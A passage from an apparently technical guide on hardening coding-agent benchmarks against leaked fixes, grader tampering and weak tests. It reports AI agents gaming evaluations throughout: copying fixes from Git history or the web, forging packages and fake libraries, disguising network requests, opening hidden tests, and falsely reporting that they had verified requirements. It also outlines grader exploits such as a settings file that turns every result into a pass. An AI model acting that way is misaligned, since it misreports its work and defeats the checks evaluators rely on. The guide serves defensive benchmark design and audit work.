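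The policy's main drawback is that it can't repair weak tests. Apart from adding one check, the engineers wrote no new tests, so they removed 33 of the 34 tasks in that category. This may have changed the mix of work in the benchmark. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, instead repaired 63 tasks without changing their descriptions. In one case, three correct patches had failed because the tests required a form of output that the description didn't mention, and they passed after the repair. In another, the new tests covered more of the error types named in the task and caught an incomplete patch that the old tests had accepted.

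The right repair depends on the fault. If the description omits a necessary fact, the designer can add it and keep the tests. If the tests miss something the description requires, adding tests is better than dropping the task, as long as the designer also checks the new tests against correct solutions that differ from the reference.

### Checks before release

Running the reference patch and an empty patch is a cheap first check, but it finds only the most obvious faults. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), an automated system built tasks with graders over 1,451 rounds. Checks that the reference solution passed and doing nothing failed rejected 349 candidates. A reviewer that compared the instructions with the grader then rejected another 638. The grader failed to check the requested result in 323 rounds and imposed an unstated requirement in 255. A designer can find many of these faults with a more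 careful procedure:

1. List every name, value, message and ordering that the tests check. Mark each one as stated in the description, settled by the existing code, or open. For the "0-0-0" task, this would immediately reveal the problem.
2. For each open item, write down a correct solution that would fail. If there is one, add the missing fact to the description, loosen the test or remove the task.
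3. Go through the description one requirement at a time, and write a patch that ignores each requirement. If such a patch passes, the tests have a gap. Include cases where several features have to work together.
4. Run the project's whole test suite on the reference patch and on several other passing patches. Leave out tests of coding style and tests that give different results on repeated runs.
5. Ask somebody who hasn't seen the tests or the reference patch to solve the task from the description. If a correct solution fails, find out which unstated choice caused it.

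An agent can make a blind attempt more cheaply than an engineer. The audit in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 for blind attempts at some of its repaired tasks. It removed 404 tasks at the repair stage, 341 of them because they failed a repair check or a blind attempt. But a model may have seen the public fix in training, which would let it fill gaps in the description from memory. For old public tasks, a human who doesn't know the project's later history can better judge whether the description is complete.

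## Closing off the answers and protecting the grader

Even a fair and thorough test can pass an agent that hasn't done the work. During a run, the agent may be able to find the published fix in the project's history or on the web. Hidden tests can't detect a copied fix, so the designer has to keep it out of reach. The agent may also be able to alter something that decides its grade, such as the program that runs the tests or the file that holds the result, and so pass with code that doesn't work. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the agent from influencing the grading.

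### Fixes left in the project's history

Most software projects use Git, which stores every past version of the code. Unless benchmark designers remove them, a task's snapshot includes later versions of the project, which an agent can search for the fix. In September 2025, a user reported that agents were doing this on SWE-bench (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*). SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later history from the container images and did more cleaning in early 2026.

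IQuestLab claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1. Wang and colleagues, who developed the auditing tool BenchJack, report that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, roughly 100 of 407, from the project history. Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1* gives a later score of 76.2%, or 26 fewer tasks solved. If the model had no access to the leaked answers in the later run, it could solve most of the tasks it had copied without them.

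The same flaw misled Poolside about its own model, Laguna M.1. The model was undergoing reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a pass. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams and colleagues were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that it was searching the project history for fixes. They found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's images. SWE-bench Multilingual's developers had removed other branches (parallel lines of development) but left tags, which mark particular versions and may lead to the fix.

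### How much copying raises a score

Cursor measured how often an agent copied fixes and how much its score depended on them. Jain describes an auditor model that read the trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. The auditor found that the agent had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and searched the project's history for it in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the passing runs. With both sources closed off, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

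The open run had about 637 passes, about 401 of which used a retrieved fix. The sealed run had about 534, only 103 fewer. If the agent had needed every fix it retrieved, it would have kept just the other 236 passes, for a score of 32%.

The agent could therefore solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. It had passed 401 tasks with a retrieved fix, which leaves 330 others in the benchmark. In the sealed run, it passed 534 tasks. Even if it solved all 330 of the others, it must also have solved 204 of the 401, or just over half. If it solved only 236 of the 330, as it had before, it must have solved 298 of the 401, or about three-quarters.

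In their work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%).

An agent may copy a fix it could have worked out itself, because copying is quicker. The share of passes with a retrieved fix measures how often the agent copies, but subtracting all of those passes would understate what it can do alone. Rerunning the tasks with the fixes sealed off is a better correction, because the drop in score measures how often the agent needed to copy. The rerun is still imperfect, since the agent may solve some tasks by remembering the fix.

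The restrictions might also lower scores by making honest work harder. That effect was probably small here, because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same conditions. But a newer model might use the web more for legitimate work and lose more points without it.

Copying also changes rankings, because some systems do it far more than others. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro when sealed, a loss of about 151 tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's table lists 18 configurations, and Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access and last when sealed. The GPT models in that table lost between 1 and 4 points, while Opus 4.8 at its highest setting lost 9. An evaluator therefore can't correct open scores by subtracting the same amount from each. The effect also varies within one system, since Cursor saw more attempts to copy when the prompt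 told the model to keep working without stopping.

Two other comparisons support this. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues describe, blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. With these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Some results change between any two runs by chance, so the net loss of 171 is a fairer measure than 186. *GameLogicBench* is a set of 72 tasks about the rules of computer games. Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran five systems on the tasks taken from public projects, with and without internet access. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they had access, and all four scored higher with it than without it.

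### Removing the history

Removing the history comes first because it is easy and takes little away from the agent. Cursor deletes the whole history before the run, replaces it with a single starting version, and restores the original for grading. Poolside removes only the history outside the current branch. This leaves the earlier changes, which can help explain why the code is the way it is. But it requires more care, as the forgotten tags in SWE-bench Multilingual show.

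Other traces of the fix can remain in the container. One SWE-bench Multilingual task comes from a bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the container had a newer version of jq installed, with the bug already fixed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that version, concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, and became more inclined to look for the fix. Designers should therefore check that the container doesn't have a later version of the project installed.

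### Limiting the network

After Poolside cleaned the history, agents tried to copy the project from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents searched web archives, another code host and package registries (public collections from which programmers install libraries). A list of blocked sites, such as the one SWE-Bench Pro Verified uses, works only if its designer has thought of every site with a copy.

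A list of permitted sites is safer. Cursor permits only package registries, so agents can still install software. But a registry may also offer the repaired version of the library the agent is supposed to fix. A designer can restrict the registry to versions that existed at the snapshot's date, as SWE-bench-Live's setup agent does when it builds containers.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is stricter and lets the agent's container reach only the service that runs the model while the agent works. The developers also disabled the web tools that some harnesses run outside the container, where the network block wouldn't affect them. Before these changes, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs had contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 had downloaded the task's own repository. Under the new rule, one Gemini run disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model service, but the block still stopped it.

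V2 restores network access for grading because 32 tasks download files then. This could be a weakness, since the agent's code also runs during grading and might use the connection. GameLogicBench avoids this by grading without a network.

Designers also need to test from inside the container that the seal works before the first run. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of evaluations in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but did have it because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

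Sealing has drawbacks. The agent can't read current documentation or examine a library's source code on GitHub, as a programmer normally would. Poolside found that blocking GitHub also interfered with installing the agent and running the verifier. Some tasks can't run offline, such as one in Terminal-Bench that starts with a video from YouTube. A sealed agent may also put its effort into getting around the missing connection. In V2, some agents that couldn't download a library made a fake one.

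Besides supplying software in advance, a designer can reduce these drawbacks by allowing network access only for tasks that need it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long projects, gives agents public internet access in 13 tasks that involve moving old software to newer platforms. In the other 56, agents can connect only to the model.

Poolside also explicitly told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. This reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, so instructions can supplement blocking access to the answers but can't replace it.

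### Grading in a clean container

An agent that can't reach the answers can still tamper with an unprotected grader. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its verifier in the container the agent had just used. To show the danger, V2's developers wrote a script that got full marks without changing any of the project's source code, by replacing the Python program with one that always reported success.

Real agents also exploited the shared container, though they may only have been trying to get their code to run. In three tasks, Gemini forged records of software packages or edited the shared store that holds them. Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each made a fake version of a library. All these runs passed in the agent's container.

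V2 now saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project in a new container, and runs the verifier there. The forged packages were outside the patch, so they weren't copied over and the runs failed. The developers also check patches for signs of forgery, such as a large new folder that imitates a third-party library, because a forgery inside the patch would still reach the new container.

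Clean containers can protect honest agents too. In a separate study of harnesses, Dan and colleagues graded the runs in the agent's own container. In 13 runs, the agent had rebuilt part of the project with a different version of Node.js from the grader's, which crashed the grader, and the runs were counted as failures. A clean container would probably have prevented this, because it would not have included the rebuilt parts.

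Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much separate grading helps by itself. They asked Opus 5 to pass 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without doing the work. Separate grading cut its success rate from 95.4% to 18.3% when it had a list of publicly known tricks, but only from 99.3% to 96.1% when it could read the verifier's code. Separate grading blocks most standard attacks, but an attacker who knows what the verifier checks can often put a false solution in the files that the verifier has to accept.

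For example, SWE-bench's verifier restores the test files that the maintainers changed, but the agent's patch can add other files. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line settings file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. A clean container would not keep this file out, because it is part of the patch. The verifier also has to remove or ignore such files.

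### Giving each program only the access it needs

A verifier usually has to run the agent's code, and that code may be able to read the expected answers or change the result. Security engineers limit such risks by giving each program only the access it needs, which is called the principle of least privilege.

In *Multi-step SWE*, the verifier builds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any program the agent already built. It runs the code under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the grade file. Before calculating the grade, it stops every process the agent's code started. It also gives a zero if the program doesn't build, the tests take too long, or fewer tests run than expected, so that an agent can't pass by preventing the difficult tests from running.

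The developers added several of these measures after attacking their own early verifiers. In one task, a process left running in the background replaced the grade with a pass. In another, a false solution passed 62 of 133 tests by reading the expected outputs from a file. In a third task, which required faster encryption code, an attack that reused stored results made one function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call, so stored results no longer work.

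### Testing the defences before release

Before release, the designer should run the reference solution and an empty solution in the final setup, with the network restricted and the grader in its own container. The reference solution may fail there because it needs a file that the new restrictions block. The empty solution shows whether doing nothing earns a pass, but neither run shows whether a false solution could pass.

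Deliberately broken solutions are a harder test of a grader. For GameLogicBench, Che and colleagues made 666 programs that each lacked one required ability, and 127 of them passed the first versions of the graders. Those programs revealed 24 missing checks in 19 of the 36 tasks they examined. Adding the checks changed only three results among the nine models they compared, because agents rarely made the mistakes that the old graders missed. But an agent that learned to exploit the gaps could have gained much more from them.

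An adversarial audit goes further by searching for a way to pass without doing the work. BenchJack automates this with a coding agent. It first maps how the benchmark produces a grade and where anything the tested agent controls enters that process. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

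| Flaw | What goes wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | Grade in a clean container |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in a file or online | Remove the files and limit the network |
| Agent's code runs in the grader | The grader executes material the agent wrote | Run that material with few permissions |
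| Manipulated judge | Text in the agent's work persuades a judge model to raise the score | Use ordinary tests, or keep the work separate from the judge's instructions |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords earn credit without the work | Check what the program does |
| Gaps in the grading logic | An easier result satisfies the check | Try deliberately broken solutions |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader believes a result that the agent could have changed | Record results where the agent's code can't write |
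| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | Remove the extra access |

Wang and colleagues also turned the list into 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. Most cover the flaws above, and the last group covers whether the designer tried to attack the benchmark before releasing it.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its attacks earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. These results don't show that real agents had inflated their scores in this way. The total of 219 is also a poor measure of the danger, because most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a flaw that affects every task can do more harm than dozens that affect one each.

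### Why some patches failed

Wang and colleagues used a coding agent to patch each benchmark against the attack BenchJack had found. The old attacks then almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

The researchers blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment that both can change. If the agent's code can alter the program that reports the test results, adding a check for one kind of alteration still leaves others possible, so the designer has to move the grader out of the agent's reach.

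This explanation doesn't fit SWE-Bench Pro, which had poor isolation and relied on results that the agent could change, but still responded well to patching. The only other benchmarks that did were AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of the four were still vulnerable. BenchJack could no longer break any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld, though a different attacker might.

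### Alternating attack and repair

A designer can repeat the process for individual tasks with what Zhong and colleagues call a hacker-fixer loop. They first asked three frontier models to pass tasks in five benchmarks without doing the work. The models saw only the task descriptions and the working environment, and succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). Zeng, Zhong and colleagues later reported the same number of successful attacks, but on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The two teams, which share several members, may have counted duplicate tasks differently. Their figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ much more, at 13 and 47 of its 89 tasks, so the true share of vulnerable tasks is uncertain.

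The loop uses three agents:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without solving the task.
2. The fixer changes the verifier so that it rejects the successful attack.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes.

The hacker then attacks the new version. The loop ends when the hacker can't find another attack or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might find without it. In one task, the score was the speed of the agent's program relative to a reference program. The hacker slowed down the reference and appeared to achieve a speedup of more than 93,000 times. A stronger model that couldn't read the code didn't find this trick in 49 attempts.

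Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the repaired verifiers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, whose tasks share one verifier, the attacker's success rate fell from 76% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added tests of the exact mathematics in a statistical program, which stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

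The KernelBench experiment had a worse version of this problem. To save money, the researchers replaced the solver with the reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading code for graphics chips, and nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use it. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed. A designer should therefore test each repair with several honest solutions that work in different ways.

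The newer version of the loop by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues starts with separate grading and puts each repair through three checks. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, the verifier regrades known good solutions, and a new agent attempts the task without seeing those solutions. After up to 15 rounds on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5's success rate when it had access to the verifier's code was 63.1%, down from 96.1% with separate grading alone. Its honest pass rate was 91.2%, close to the original 93.1%. Without the three checks, the honest pass rate fell to 71.2%.

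Alternating between attacks and repairs worked better than collecting many attacks and making one repair. With the same checks, a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks left Opus 5 with a success rate of 83.3%. In the loop, the hacker could study each repaired version, and it often found a weakness in the repair itself. In one task, the hacker disabled the function that compared results, the fixer wrote a new one, and the hacker then found a way to replace it.

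A success rate of 63.1% is still high. Agents don't normally see the verifier's code during a run, and without it Opus 5 succeeded in only 12.1% of attempts on the repaired tasks. But many benchmarks publish their verifiers, so a model could learn the code in training or find it online. Designers of public benchmarks should therefore plan for attackers who have read the verifier's code.

Some tasks can be gamed no matter how the verifier is changed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. A verifier inside the container cannot distinguish this from an ordinary deletion, so the designer would need a different environment. A verifier also cannot stop a developer from giving the agent the answers through the harness. Zhong and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, because a developer who controls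 the harness can get around any defence in the benchmark's code.

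## Checking how each passing run earned its pass

Sealing an environment closes only the routes to the answer that the designer knows about. Finding the others requires reading the trajectories of runs that passed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Scale AI's work on SWE-Bench Pro. Blocking access to one task's fix in the project's history stopped an earlier agent's trick from working. But the container still held a readable copy of the hidden test, and one of seven new runs opened it.

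Sealing also does not fix weak tests. In a task from the Flipt project, a version setting had to default to "1.0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the default, then removed it when existing tests broke. It still reported that it had verified every requirement. The run passed because the hidden tests did not check the default.

### Scale AI's audit

Luo and colleagues audit every run that earned full marks, in four stages:

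1. A program scans the trajectory for signs of a shortcut, such as reading the project's history, contacting outside websites or touching files that affect the grade. If the agent read the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted.
2. A model judge reads the trajectory, the scan results, the verifier's output and the submitted work. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation, and treats it as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.
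3. A second judge argues the opposite side. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the first judge rejected the pass, the second sees the reasons and tests whether the evidence supports them.
4. If the two disagree, another model decides. This changed 7.9% of cases.

The judges need direct evidence of three things to call a pass a violation: a mechanism (the agent bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work), intent (it did so knowingly), and grade relevance (this affected the grade, or the agent meant it to). In one test-writing task, the agent went to a public website and downloaded the file it was supposed to write, which was the mechanism. It had asked for the "verbatim" source, which showed intent, and details from that file appeared in its submission, which connected the download to the grade.

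Another agent wrote the seven requested tests but put them in a new file, when the grading rules required an existing one. Its pass was unearned but not a violation. The two cases need different fixes, because better grading would catch the misplaced tests, while preventing the file from being copied would require a closed network.

In one borderline case, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduced an image. After comparing its output with the original, it added a correction for one row of pixels, which raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, above the pass mark of 0.99. The judges found too little evidence for a violation, though a stricter reader could reasonably call the correction hardcoding.

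### Violations rose, then fell

The audit covered 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro varied most:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate (95% interval) | Tasks with other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% (15–38%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% (60–84%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% (4–25%) | 0 |
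| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% (1–7%) | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% (59–76%) | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% (0–4%) | 4 |

On the 49 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. A single bad attempt marks a task as a violation, so the extra attempts could only have raised Opus 4.7's rate and do not explain the increase.

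The later fall is partly a selection effect, because a model that stops using a shortcut may fail the task, and failed tasks drop out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Most of the drop remains on the 36 tasks that both models passed, where the cheating rate fell from 67% to 11%. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, without a violation.

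These figures do not show that the newer models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not equalise access to the internet or the project's history. Most of the fall came from a drop in runs that used leaked solutions, and closing off the history could have had the same effect. The Claude models also ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in a different harness, SWE-agent, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies. The rates also don't apply to the whole benchmark. Two models passed all 104 tasks in the sample, which suggests that it contained a disproportionate share of tasks models can pass.

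Counting only violations can understate the number of unearned passes. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, Fable 5 had violations on only 2 of 21 tasks but other unearned passes on 8 more, so its passes were doubtful on nearly half of the tasks.

There is little evidence that the judges are accurate. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. One answer was far more common than the other, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers agreed on all three labels for 31 runs, and the automated audit matched them on every one. But these were the runs that people found clear, and even for runs like these, 31 matches out of 31 are compatible with an error rate as high as about 9%.

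### Tests that make cheating measurable

Researchers can check a judge more thoroughly on runs where they know whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* produces such runs by changing the tests of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the instructions. It tells the agent to follow the instructions and to stop if a test is wrong. An agent that obeys will fail, so a pass counts as cheating. The benchmark excludes any altered SWE-bench task that the reference patch or an empty patch could still pass.

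GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. These rates do not apply to ordinary benchmarks, because the agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero.

Model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the agent works across many files. A judge that works well on short programs may therefore miss half of the cheating in a real repository.

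*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with held-out tests. It gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with most of the tests in an editable file and the rest hidden. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code passed the visible tests seven times with hardcoded answers or rough shortcuts. The hidden tests, which in principle should catch such programs, missed three of the seven. They also wrongly flagged two honest attempts, for reasons such as a missed edge case or slow code.

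A judge that read only the problem and the final program did better, and adding the held-out tests helped little. However, people reviewed only 27 suspicious cases and spot-checked some of the others, so the study could not measure how much cheating the judge missed.

On the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers. One problem required any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but its test accepted only one arbitrary pair. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with fair tests. Fixing unfair tests may therefore reduce cheating as well as grading errors.

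*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses software instead of a judge to detect cheating. It puts each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note telling the agent not to explore it, and logs any access to those files. When the note was the only warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction not to exploit weaknesses reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs with only the note, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% with the explicit ban.

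The log is reliable evidence that an agent opened the files, but not that it needed them to pass. It also doesn't record any other kind of cheating, so Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. In the log, that run counts the same as one in which the agent hid what it had done.

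Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Four of the models that Roth and colleagues studied cheated on 78–100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks but at most 2% of *EvilGenie* tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted solutions and least on *ImpossibleBench*. An evaluator therefore can't correct a model's SWE-bench score by subtracting its cheating rate on one of these tests.

### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

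In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI searched its old evaluation records for successful cheating. Several model reviewers read each trajectory along with the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed each reported case of successful cheating.

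Hamin and Edelman report that agents on SWE-bench Verified passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. In one case of grader gaming, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead. The grader-gaming rate was 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents could crash a server without using the intended security flaw. These figures are lower bounds, and CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

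Kouremetis (2026) found far more cheating in *Every Model Cheats*, a later audit of 22 models on 23 security tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, their average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts succeeded without cheating. CAISI had found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, another set of security tasks. The two studies used different models, tasks and review methods, so the gap does not show how much cheating has grown.

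Recent models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures this in 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than a coding benchmark needs. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The rates are therefore more useful for deciding which systems to audit closely than for estimating how much their benchmark scores are inflated.

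### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If people have labelled a sample of runs, an evaluator can use it to correct the rate that a judge reports. Let *c* be the true share of passes that involved cheating, *s* the share of cheated passes the judge catches, and *a* the share of honest passes it wrongly flags. The judge will then flag a share

*f* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*a*, which gives *c* = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

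*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical testing. Suppose a system passes 500 of 625 tasks, a score of 80%, and the judge flags 70 of the passes (14%). In the labelled sample, the judge caught 50% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05) = 20%, or 100 passes:

| Invented results | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
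|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All passes | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Removing the flagged runs would give a score of 68.8% (430 of 625). The corrected estimate is 64% (400 of 625). The correction makes the total more accurate but does not show which 50 of the unflagged runs involved cheating.

Small changes in the judge's error rates can greatly change the estimate. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs instead of 5%, the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. If the 50% catch rate came from only 40 cheated runs, its margin of error would be about 15 points, and the estimate could range from roughly 15% to 31%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *a* are close together, because the judge then barely distinguishes cheating from honest work.

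Using the same error rates for several models also assumes that the judge assesses every model's runs equally accurately. That is doubtful, because models cheat in different ways. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks.

When a judge reports a cheating rate of zero, no correction can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that such a judge may have seen only honest runs or may be unable to recognise cheating, and that only independent human labels can show which is the case. The labelled sample must therefore include runs that the judge did not flag.

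A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. CAISI found that its reviewers did much better once they had the intended solution, the original grade, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that were never flagged. High overall agreement with people can hide missed cheating. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), panels of model judges agreed with humans 87.8% of the time, but a judge that never flagged cheating could reach that figure if only 12% of the runs involved any.

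### Scoring a run that cheated

After an audit finds the cheated runs, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 60 honestly, passes 20 by copying the fix and fails 20. When it retries the 20 copied tasks without access to the fixes, it solves 10.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the cheated passes | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Discard them | 60 of 80 | 75% |
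| Count them as failures | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Repair the tasks and rerun | 70 of 100 | 70% |

Discarding cheated runs is safe only when they are very rare. Roth and colleagues found that agents cheat more on harder tasks, so discarding those runs leaves an easier test.

Counting cheated runs as failures is simple and removes the reward for cheating. The evaluation group METR (2026) does this as standard. Its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete would have been more than 20 times as high if it had counted cheating as success. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs by hand when they are rare and failing them automatically when they are common. But failing every cheated run can greatly understate a model's ability. In Cursor's sealed rerun, Opus 4.8 solved many of the tasks for which it had previously copied the fix.

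A rerun is therefore the better measure of ability, as long as every system attempts the repaired task. Rerunning only the system that cheated would give it a second chance the others did not get. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had passed by downloading a published description of a robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access, each model had three more attempts, and only one of the nine attempts passed. The evaluator also has to audit the new passes.

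When a rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can report both the raw pass rate and the rate without cheating, as Kouremetis does. Both rates also help buyers, who may care whether an agent follows rules as well as whether it can do the work. In either case, the instructions should state the rules, because otherwise the score may depend on how each model interprets an unclear task.

Evaluators should count failed attempts to cheat separately. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested kept trying to obtain the answers to hard tasks even when the environment did not contain them. If such an agent then solves the task honestly, its pass is sound evidence of ability, but the attempt is still some evidence of how it might behave elsewhere.

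### What the trajectory leaves out

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in normal use. Gui describes a DeepSeek model that noted in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark, then searched for a leftover copy of the fix. Other models may become more careful when they notice a test, which could partly explain a low cheating rate. The note in Roth and colleagues' planted folder even mentions benchmark tasks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making test environments look like ordinary projects and comparing the results with records of normal use.

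Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for some actions, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models. An audit that requires proof of intent will therefore miss some deliberate cheating, so it should also count unearned passes whose cause is unclear.

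Reviewers also can't tell from a trajectory whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it from training. The trajectory may omit searches a harness ran outside the container, or answers a developer supplied in a hidden part of the prompt, so reviewers need the complete instructions and tool records.

Reviewers can miss an unearned pass even in a complete record if they don't know what to look for. Outsiders could use SWE-bench's public trajectories to check old leaderboard entries, but only once they knew that the project history contained fixes.

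## Running the agents and calculating the uncertainty

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a benchmark for agents, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) attributes such gaps to differences in the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. Developers had also copied many competitors' figures from other tables, so a single table could mix results from different setups. Even with the same setup, scores vary by chance from run to run.

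### What to fix and report

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version |
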